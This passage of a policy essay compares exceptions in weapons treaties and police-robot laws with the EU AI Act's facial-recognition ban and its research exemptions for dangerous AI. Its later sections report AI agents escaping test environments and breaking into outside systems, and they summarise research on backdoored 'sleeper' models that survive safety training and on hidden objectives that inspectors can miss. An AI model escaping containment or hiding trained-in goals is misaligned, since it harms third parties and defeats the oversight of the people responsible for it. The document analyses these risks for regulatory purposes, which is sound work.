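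Becker's choice shows how an exception can help a restriction become law. His broader bill had failed in 2013, and the 2015 bill passed only because of the amendment, according to *House Votes to Allow Non-Lethal Weapons on Drones After Heated Debate*, a post on the local political site Say Anything Blog. North Dakotans got a warrant rule that they might not otherwise have had. But the law also treated less-lethal weapons as acceptable on drones, even though WNIJ noted that police Tasers had killed at least 39 people in the United States in 2015 by late August.

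Later attempts to remove the exception failed. In 2017, Becker introduced a bill to ban "lethal, less lethal, or nonlethal weapons" on police drones, but the House voted to keep non-lethal weapons legal. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1231* proposed the same ban in 2019 and also did not become law.

### The 2025 law on police robots

In 2025 the North Dakota House passed a bill that applied the state's drone rules to robots, which would have barred police from putting a lethal weapon on any robot. The bill defined a robot as anything that "senses, processes, and acts using technology". In testimony printed in the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *2025 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2025), Sheriff Jesse Jahner of Cass County pointed out that this definition would have included body cameras and licence plate readers. The bill would also have stopped the regional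 bomb squad from using its robot, which carries a "disruptor cannon" for disabling explosives, and officers might have had to handle bombs themselves.

His objection was sound. The Senate responded with two exceptions and a narrower definition, which it took almost word for word from a technology industry group. Under the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1613* (2025), a robot may use a lethal weapon against a dangerous object, such as a bomb. It may also use one against a person, to prevent an imminent risk of death or serious injury, if an officer could lawfully have used lethal force. In both cases a person must control the weapon remotely, and the robot must not be able to activate it autonomously. The final bill passed with no votes against it.

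The bomb squad needed only the exception for objects. The exception for people resembles an earlier proposal by the bill's sponsor, Jared Hendrix, but lacks several of its safeguards. That proposal would have required that police have no reasonable alternative, that a supervising officer normally approve the decision, and that police report each use of deadly force to the attorney general within 24 hours. The final law requires each police agency to adopt a policy naming who may authorise force, and to document any deployment of a robot armed with a lethal weapon. It does not require a report to anyone outside the agency.

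On less-lethal weapons, however, the 2025 law is stricter than the old one. A drone or robot may carry such a weapon only if a person controls it remotely and the machine cannot activate the weapon autonomously. North Dakota's legislators therefore kept the disputed exception but banned what is probably its most dangerous future use, a drone that chooses whom to stun.

The law counts a machine as a robot only if it operates at least partly autonomously. A machine that an officer steers throughout, like the one in Dallas, may therefore fall outside the limits on lethal weapons, though general rules on police force would still apply to it.

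The other gap in the state's drone law lies between its definitions of lethal and less-than-lethal weapons. The law defines a lethal weapon as one "designed to cause serious bodily injury or death", and a less-than-lethal weapon as one that does not create a substantial risk of either when a trained person uses it. A weapon that was not designed to kill but often does fits neither definition. The gas that Russian forces used in Moscow would be an example. Read literally, the law neither bans such a weapon nor requires a person to control it, though a court might well reject that reading.

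### The case for armed police robots

Police officers who opposed the early versions of the North Dakota bill made a strong case that drones and robots protect officers by keeping them away from threats. Jason Freedman, the police chief of Grand Forks, wrote that this distance also makes officers less likely to escalate a confrontation. Casey Yunck, a sergeant and drone pilot, added that a police force can replace a damaged robot but not a dead officer. A robot can also carry a loudspeaker to someone who has barricaded himself in a house, so negotiators can talk to him from outside his line of fire.

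Most of this testimony was about machines that watch and communicate, so it supports unarmed robots better than armed ones. Police in the United States usually justify a shooting by the danger to an officer or a bystander. If only a robot is in danger, that justification mostly no longer applies, and officers can wait. Sending a robot could therefore reduce shootings even if it is unarmed.

An armed robot can help when a gunman is still killing people and officers cannot reach him safely. Such situations do occur, and police in Dallas believed they faced something similar. Officers could also use a robot with a less-lethal weapon in some cases where they would otherwise shoot. But because the operator faces no personal risk, they might use armed robots in situations where they would otherwise have talked or waited. Police have used robots to kill too rarely for anyone to measure which effect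 is larger.

### What the EU ban covers

Article 5(1)(h) of the European Union's AI Act bans the use of "real-time" remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in publicly accessible places for law enforcement, with three exceptions. Remote biometric identification means identifying people without their active involvement by comparing their faces, or other features such as their gait, with a database. Unlocking a phone with one's face does not count, because the phone only checks whether the user is who they claim to be.

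The ban applies only if the system identifies people remotely, works in real time, operates in a publicly accessible place and serves law enforcement. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains that police cannot escape the ban by adding a short delay or putting up a sign that calls a square private. A shop that scans customers on its own behalf to catch thieves falls outside the ban, but the Act treats its system as high-risk and other privacy law applies. Searches for missing people also fall outside the ban in countries that treat them as an administrative matter rather than a criminal one.

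The AI Act defines law enforcement broadly, as preventing, investigating, detecting or prosecuting crimes, carrying out sentences and protecting public security. This broad definition widens the ban in Article 5, so police can use live facial recognition only for the narrower purposes listed as exceptions. A broad reading of "law enforcement" has the opposite effect in the CWC, where the term defines an exception to the ban.

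The three permitted purposes are:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in Annex II, if national law allows a maximum sentence of at least four years for it.

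Except in some terrorism cases, police may use live facial recognition only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for. This rule doesn't limit whose faces they scan during the search. Suppose, with invented numbers, that police looking for an abducted child scan the faces of 50,000 people at a station, and the system wrongly matches one in 10,000. It would produce about five false alarms even if the child never came near the station.

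The ban also covers only live use, so a police force may buy the cameras and software and use them to search recorded footage after an event. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, a guide from a network of digital rights groups, notes that the Act allows these retrospective searches subject to procedural rules. The Center for Democracy and Technology warned in 2023 that wide exemptions would make police facial recognition "the rule and not the exception", according to Biometric Update's *Recommendations on remote biometric identification from CDT Europe*.

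### Permission, urgency and reporting

A member state's police cannot rely on the exceptions until the state passes a law allowing them to. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, that law has to specify which of the three purposes it permits, which Annex II crimes it covers and who approves each use. States may allow less than the Act does, or nothing at all, so police powers will differ from country to country. The EU treaties also partly exempt Denmark and Ireland from these rules.

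Before deploying live facial recognition, police must assess its effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. The assessment must describe how long and how often they will use the system, which groups it will affect, what could go wrong and how people will supervise it. A judge or an independent administrative authority must then approve each use in advance, after considering whether that use is necessary, proportionate and limited enough in duration, area and targets.

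In an emergency, police may start using live facial recognition without approval, but only if getting it first is "effectively and objectively impossible". They must request approval within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. This lets police respond to a bomb threat at night, but 24 hours is also long enough to scan a whole demonstration before any judge hears about it.

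The Act forbids basing a decision that harms a person legally, such as an arrest, on the system's output alone. Future of Privacy Forum also describes a requirement that two trained people separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. Even if all five alarms at the station were false, two careful officers could catch every mistake. But the Act weakens this requirement by letting national law waive it for police where it would be disproportionate.

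Each use must also be reported to the national data protection authority and to the market surveillance authority, which supervises AI products. According to the European Commission's *Recital 36*, both should report to the Commission every year. The Commission must then publish annual reports based on the combined figures, without sensitive operational details. Outsiders should therefore be able to see how often police use the exceptions, but perhaps not whether a particular use was justified.

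### The record since February 2025

The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it applied only from 2 August 2026. The ban therefore lacked its main penalties for 18 months, and several countries had not yet chosen authorities to supervise it.

This delay limits what anyone can conclude from the first official review, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). At a consultation meeting in May 2025, only about three months after the ban began, most of the member states present saw no need to change the list of banned practices, and nine confirmed this in writing. The governments said they lacked practical experience and concrete cases. Their answers show that they were not pressing to widen the police exceptions, but do not show that the safeguards work.

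EU lawmakers first amended Article 5's list of bans in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added bans on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on those that produce child sexual abuse material. It left the limits on police use of live facial recognition unchanged.

Hungary posed the most serious challenge to the ban. In March 2025, about six weeks after the ban took effect, its parliament passed a law that allowed the authorities to prohibit Budapest Pride in the name of child protection. The law let police use facial recognition to identify attendees of a prohibited event, who could be fined up to 200,000 forints (roughly 500 euros).

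None of the three exceptions in Article 5 covers this. Attending a banned march is not a serious crime listed in Annex II, and it is punished with a fine, while the exception requires a crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. If Hungarian police had matched faces during the march, or almost immediately afterwards, they would have violated the ban. Hungary could answer that its police send recorded images to a forensic institute for later comparison, which the ban on live recognition does not cover. The dispute would then be over how long a delay makes a search retrospective, which the Act does not define in minutes or hours.

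More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest on 28 June 2025 despite the threat, and police later said they would not take action against those who had attended. The turnout does not prove that surveillance has no chilling effect, because many people came to protest against the law and nobody can count those who stayed at home. Hungary's law is at least a warning about the gap between the rules for live and retrospective searches. But it is too early to call it erosion without evidence that other governments have copied the law or stopped objecting to it.

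The rules on retrospective facial recognition may also take effect later than planned. They are among the Act's rules on high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed postponing those until as late as December 2027. EDRi argues that police may not use retrospective systems until their national law meets the Act's conditions. A government that wants to use them in the meantime is likely to disagree.

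### Compared with the police exception for chemicals

Article 5 has nearly all the safeguards that the CWC's exception for law enforcement lacks.

| Safeguard | EU exceptions for live facial recognition | CWC exception for law enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | Three listed purposes | "Law enforcement", with no definition |
| Starting position | No police use until a national law allows it | Use allowed if types and quantities fit |
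| Limits on each use | Time, place and people | None stated |
| Outside approval | Judge or independent authority, for each use | None |
| Emergencies | Request approval within 24 hours | No procedure |
| Prior assessment | Effects on fundamental rights | None |
| Checks on the result | People must confirm a match | None |
| Disclosure | Registration, notice of each use and annual reports | Declaration of riot control agents only |
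| Review | Commission reviews the banned list every year | Review conferences, usually every five years |
| Possession | No limit | Banned without a permitted purpose |

The CWC is stricter than the AI Act only on possession. Under the AI Act, a city may install cameras capable of live recognition at every station and switch the function on when an exception applies. A future government that ignored the rules would already have the equipment and could begin mass surveillance very soon after deciding to.

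The EU could write more detailed rules partly because its members share courts and have accepted far more outside control than CWC members have. Russia or the United States would hardly have let the OPCW approve a hostage rescue. But much of the EU procedure relies on national bodies, so the CWC could have required each state to get approval from its own judges, assess the medical risks beforehand and report to the OPCW afterwards, without giving foreigners a say in the operation.

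Such a rule would also have eased the conflict between secrecy and supervision, because a judge can review a plan in private, without the hostage-takers learning which drug to prepare for. The authorities in Moscow had enough time to ask a judge, so they probably could not have claimed an emergency exemption. A Russian judge might well have approved the gas, but a prior assessment of the medical risks could still have exposed the gaps in the rescue plan before anyone released the gas.

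## Limits on dangerous AI capabilities: exceptions for research, testing and protective work

The EU's ban on live facial recognition limits one use of AI. Lawmakers and AI companies have also tried to limit what the most capable models can do, or to require precautions once a model has dangerous abilities. They worry mainly about models that can break into computers, help someone make a biological weapon or design more powerful AI. Such rules are hard to write without exceptions, because researchers need dangerous models to study, and defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers.

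### The research exemptions in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires companies that put the most powerful general-purpose models on the EU market to assess and reduce their models' "systemic risks", but it does not ban dangerous capabilities. Article 2 has two exemptions for research.

Article 2(6), the science exemption, covers AI built and put to use for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8), the pre-market exemption, covers "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service", but not "testing in real world conditions".

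Recital 25 of the EU AI Act states that the law should support innovation and respect the freedom of science, but that an AI system not developed solely for scientific research stays subject to the Act even when people use it for research. A company therefore cannot exempt a commercial chatbot by giving it to scientists.

The word "sole" makes the science exemption narrow. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memo from the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that it covers only AI that a developer builds and uses exclusively for science. Pistillo takes the distinction between science and product development from the EU's law on industrial chemicals, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. The equivalent for AI would be small experiments in a closed setting, such as ones that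 study how a model's internal computations work. Making a company's training process more efficient would count as product development.

Pistillo saw problems with this test. Some pure science is done on an enormous scale, such as the work at CERN's particle collider, so scale may be a poor guide. Purpose is also unclear, because a company may use a purely scientific discovery in its next commercial model.

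Research exemptions also raise a problem for AI that they do not raise for chemicals, because research is one of the uses of AI that regulators fear. AI that designs and trains its successors might improve faster than people can check it. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, lists "capabilities to automate AI research and development" among the sources of systemic risk. A broad research exemption would cover such automation. Pistillo reads the science exemption as not covering it, because a company that improves its own models is developing a product, but he called the whole subject an open question.

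The pre-market exemption applies until a product reaches the market. That suits most products, which cannot hurt customers before they are sold. But a capable AI agent can do damage while its developer is still testing it. Some American states regulate more of the development phase. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their models. The Illinois law applies to developing models as well as deploying them, according to Zhang (2026) on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, although the main disclosure duties in these state laws still begin at deployment.

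### Whether the exemption covers agents that escape from a test

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations.

Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the European Commission's AI Office, which considered them insufficient and asked for more. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) presented this as the first test of the Act's enforcement. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026).

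Some lawyers think the Commission has no power over these incidents. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also quotes his view that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent has been put into service.

The Act's text supports him on that point. Article 3 defines putting into service as supplying a system for first use, to a customer or for the developer's own use in the EU, "for its intended purpose". A developer that loses control of an agent has not supplied it in this sense. The rule that real-world testing is not exempt does not clearly help the Commission, because the Act defines such testing as something a developer does to gather data outside a laboratory, and in these cases the developers had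 meant to keep the agents inside.

An anonymous Commission official gave Euronews a different interpretation, saying the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could enforce it if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

The comparison is reasonable as far as harm goes, since Hugging Face's customers in the EU were affected regardless of what the developer intended. But developers have to take precautions against an escape before it happens. If the exemption lasts until a model gets out, a developer with a badly secured test environment breaks no rule unless it is unlucky enough to have a model escape, and inspectors have no reason to visit until one has.

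The Commission has a better argument about what the companies did before the escapes. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, requires developers to manage systemic risk "along the entire model lifecycle", including during development. A company that sells a model may therefore have broken its duties while still building it. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

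This argument works best for a model that is on the market. Arnold and Llerena write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that OpenAI's agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one. OpenAI reported that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role" (quoted in Andrš, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, 2026). The pre-market exemption is therefore most likely to protect the model that apparently did the most damage.

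Andrš argues that even models a company never releases may fall under the Act. Recital 97 gives this some support, since a model counts as being on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The recital makes an exception for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. The case may therefore depend on whether OpenAI's staff were already using the research model for their ordinary work before the test.

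The exemption also affects whether regulators hear about such incidents. OpenAI told the AI Office about its breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report this breach but may not require reports of future ones. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission's scientific advisers are concerned that many incidents may already go unreported.

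Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that formal investigations could begin that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales. Five months between the incident and a possible investigation is short compared with the nineteen years between the Moscow siege and the OPCW vote. But AI companies release new models every few months, so several more may come out before anyone settles what the exemption means.

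Research exempt under Article 2(8) must still follow "applicable Union law", and hacking is a crime throughout the EU. But EU rules on hacking require intent, which is hard to show when a company did not want its agent to escape. In the United States, a legal non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

So far the exemption looks like a gap in regulation, similar to the Act's exclusion for national security. No public evidence shows that either company tested its models less carefully because of the exemption. Both disclosed what had happened, which is very different from keeping a stock of fentanyl secret and defending its use as law enforcement.

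### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill in Congress in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of the bill, defines superintelligence by what it can do. The term covers any AI system that has, or "can easily be modified" to have, abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. It also covers AI able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity".

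The bill would ban developing or deploying such systems, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

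The sponsors' one-page summary has no exception for research, testing or defence. It may have left one out, but the plan it describes has little room for an exception, since the new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The agency would also look for dangerous capabilities and supervise their removal. Its staff or contractors would have to test for those capabilities, so the government would need some permission to handle what the bill forbids.

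The bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. This is plausible, since the sponsors' examples of dangerous capabilities include "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks", which agents did in July. The main definition might cover current systems too. If a model matched the average professional at 60 tasks out of 100, someone would have to decide whether 60 is "a broad range". The word "match" also makes the definition easier to meet than "exceed" alone would.

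Supporters can answer that today's most advanced systems are already dangerous and that the ban should cover them. But banning popular products would create great pressure for exceptions, and companies would ask for exceptions for specific purposes, such as medicine or science. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, has already argued that the ban would slow medical and scientific progress (ITIF 2026).

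In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, takes a position between the two sides. He supports a federal AI agency and perhaps a pause of several years, but not a permanent ban by one country.

The EU Act lets developers do almost anything before release, so it can miss a dangerous model in a laboratory. The American superintelligence bill would cover that model, but it might also cover a chatbot that helps with homework, because it has a broad definition and no list of permitted purposes. The CWC avoids both problems for chemicals by starting with a broad definition based on harm and then listing permitted purposes.

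Reason reported that in November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority. Such a ban would affect fewer products, but exempting research would be harder because the banned activity would be a form of research. A general exception for research would remove most of the ban.

### The SAFE AI Act and companies' own thresholds

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. A pre-market exemption like the EU's would defeat much of this, because the evaluators would mainly examine models before release. Liability for unintended actions would also avoid the European argument about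 whether an escape counts as putting a model into service. However, most of the measures would take 18 months to start, and the draft could still change.

AI companies have written limits for themselves. Pistillo collected the thresholds that three of them had set by 2025 for AI that does AI research. OpenAI's covered a model's ability to accelerate AI research, including improvements to itself. One of Anthropic's was the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher". Google DeepMind's covered models that make AI progress much faster than in the past.

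When a model crosses one of these thresholds, the company has to add safeguards but can keep the model and continue working on it, so the threshold is not a ban. The company also runs the tests and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. Its own research needs no exception because the policy mainly restricts what other people can do with the model or steal from the company.

Some policies have an exception for outsiders. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2025, allows the company to give "trusted users" a model with fewer safeguards if other controls provide equal assurance. These controls could include vetting the users, monitoring them and keeping logs.

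The incidents of 2026 led OpenAI to tighten its rules on research. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it said that training of its most advanced models now runs without live internet access, and that a model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff. These rules cover part of the period that the EU exempts, but OpenAI wrote them and can change them.

### Why safety researchers want an exemption

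Safety researchers sometimes deliberately train models to misbehave. They call these "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), for example, trained models to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared, then tested whether standard safety training removed the hidden behaviour. It did not, and the behaviour was most persistent in the largest models. A developer that relied on safety training alone would have wrongly believed that its model was safe.

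A ban on models with listed dangerous traits could make such experiments illegal unless it had an exception for them. Testing raises the same problem. To find out whether a model can help make a pathogen, a company has to try to get that help from it, often with the normal safeguards turned off. If the law punished whoever discovered a forbidden ability, companies would have a reason not to look for it.

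*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) raises a further complaint from university researchers. Scientists routinely publish their models and code on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, which may end their protection under the EU exemptions and make them liable under the Act. The exemptions could therefore cover a large company that secretly tests a very powerful model but not a student who shares a small one.

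An exception for safety research also carries a risk, because anyone can call their work safety research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Pistillo would classify training that repairs weaknesses in a company's current models as product development, even though many people would call it safety work.

Limiting the size and location of experiments would make the exemption harder to abuse. Most of the model organisms that Pistillo cites ran in closed settings, and many useful experiments need only small models. But Hubinger and colleagues found the strongest effect in their largest models, so an exemption that covered only small ones might prevent researchers from studying the most important problems. A reasonable compromise would exempt small experiments automatically and require permission for large ones.

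### Vetted access for defenders

Companies also make exceptions for people who protect computers or prepare for disease outbreaks. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected technology companies and maintainers of important software access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. Anthropic did not offer the model to the public at the time.

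OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, announced in February 2026, is open to more people. Individuals verify their identity, and companies can apply on behalf of whole teams. OpenAI still monitors what users do and forbids them to attack systems without permission.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) describes a biology programme for vetted institutions. OpenAI considers each applicant's intended use and its biosafety and security controls. Approved users get detailed answers that could be used for good or harm, but the model still refuses to help turn a pathogen into a weapon. This exception is narrower than the one for biodefence in the Biological Weapons Convention, under which each state judges its own protective work.

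Protective work with AI does benefit computer security. In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed HAWK yet, so attackers gained almost nothing from the discovery.

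Flaws in software that people already use are different, because knowledge of a flaw allows a maintainer to repair it and an attacker to exploit it. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. That is a repair rate of about 4%. The rate should rise as maintainers catch up, but for now the programme has produced a long list of known weaknesses that would be valuable to a thief.

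The faster maintainers repair a flaw, the less likely attackers are to find it first. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers have a 5% chance each month of finding a given flaw on their own. If the repair takes one month, the chance that they find it first is 5%. If it takes six months, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Publishing a repair creates another risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to learn what was wrong. This makes users who are slow to update easier targets.

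The best argument for vetted access is that attackers will probably get similar models anyway. If they do, keeping the strongest models from defenders only removes the defenders' head start. This argument is weaker for biology, because a software company can send out a fix in days but a vaccine takes months at best. Knowledge of a new pathogen may therefore favour attackers for much longer than knowledge of a software flaw, which is a good reason to keep refusing help with weapons even to approved laboratories.

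Vetting has weaknesses of its own. Criminals can steal an approved user's account, and an honest company may employ a dishonest person. The company that sells access also decides who qualifies, so it has a commercial reason to approve too many customers. It could also be too strict and exclude small organisations, volunteers or foreign hospitals that need protection as much as large firms do.

Still, vetted access is easier to supervise than the CWC's exception for law enforcement. A state that owns a sedative gas can use it without telling anyone, but a defender who uses a model on the developer's computers leaves a record of each request, and the developer can cut off access at any time.

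### Which weapons safeguards carry over to AI

The safeguards on weapons exceptions that worked best were limits that somebody could measure and check. The table gives the closest AI equivalent of each.

| Safeguard | Example from weapons treaties | Closest version for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | One tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals | Cap on computing power for exempt research | Does not limit copies that run elsewhere |
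| Place | One small facility per state | Sealed test environment | Capable agents may get out |
| Declaration | Yearly reports on stocks | Register of exempt projects, with access logs | Developers may leave things out |
| Permission | Advance notice of chemical transfers | Licence for each user or project | Accounts can be stolen |
| Time | Deadlines for destroying stocks | Access that expires | Users keep what they have learned |
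| Inspection | OPCW visits | Outside evaluators | Few experts, and companies guard secrets |

Quantity caps work for nerve agents because making another tonne takes materials, equipment and time, whereas copying a model takes almost none of these. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte and takes about 13 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. A rule that let each laboratory keep only one dangerous model would therefore achieve little.

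A cap on computing power is a better substitute, because training and running large models takes many expensive chips. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (fragment of a word) in the training data. A small research model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, would take about 9 × 10²⁰ operations. The EU Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, about 11,000 times as many. Lawmakers could exempt experiments well below that threshold without exempting the most powerful models.

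The cap would have to cover all the computing power used to train a model, including any later training. Otherwise a laboratory could take a powerful existing model, retrain it to do something dangerous using little extra computing power, and describe the result as a small experiment. California's SB 53 adds later training to the total, as Zhang notes. Regulators would still have to lower the cap from time to time, because better methods can produce the same ability with less computing power.

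Anthropic found its three breaches by reviewing logs of earlier tests, and might never have learned about them otherwise. But it chose to do this review, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. A legal duty to keep logs of exempt research, and to let a regulator read them, would make such discoveries depend less on goodwill.

Licences and time limits suit vetted outside users better than research inside a company. A developer can give a hospital's security team access for 90 days and then ask it to apply again. But scientists who build a dangerous model still have it after their permit expires. A licence for their work would need to specify what happens to the model afterwards, much as the Mine Ban Treaty allows countries to keep mines only for training and for developing clearance methods.

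**Inspection** probably carries over to AI best, if inspectors get enough access. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025), three of four teams discovered a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. The team that failed could only talk to the model, while the others could also examine its internal workings and training data. Inspectors who are only allowed to question a model could therefore miss what they are looking for.

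The European AI Office has been able to investigate companies, order corrections and impose fines since August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press. The European Commission says a panel of 60 independent experts supports the office. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028. The AI Office has stronger powers than the Illinois auditors, but under the reading Scannell defends, it could not use them on a model still in testing.

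Companies will resist deep inspection because someone who can examine a model closely may also learn how to copy or misuse it, a concern that also troubled weapons inspectors. Evaluators could reduce this risk by working on the company's premises and taking no files away. They would also need security checks.

None of these tools works well once a model's weights (the numbers that make it run) are public. Anyone can then run the model on their own computers, without a licence that could be withdrawn or logs that an inspector could read. An exception for research or defence then has little practical effect, because attackers have the same access as everyone else.
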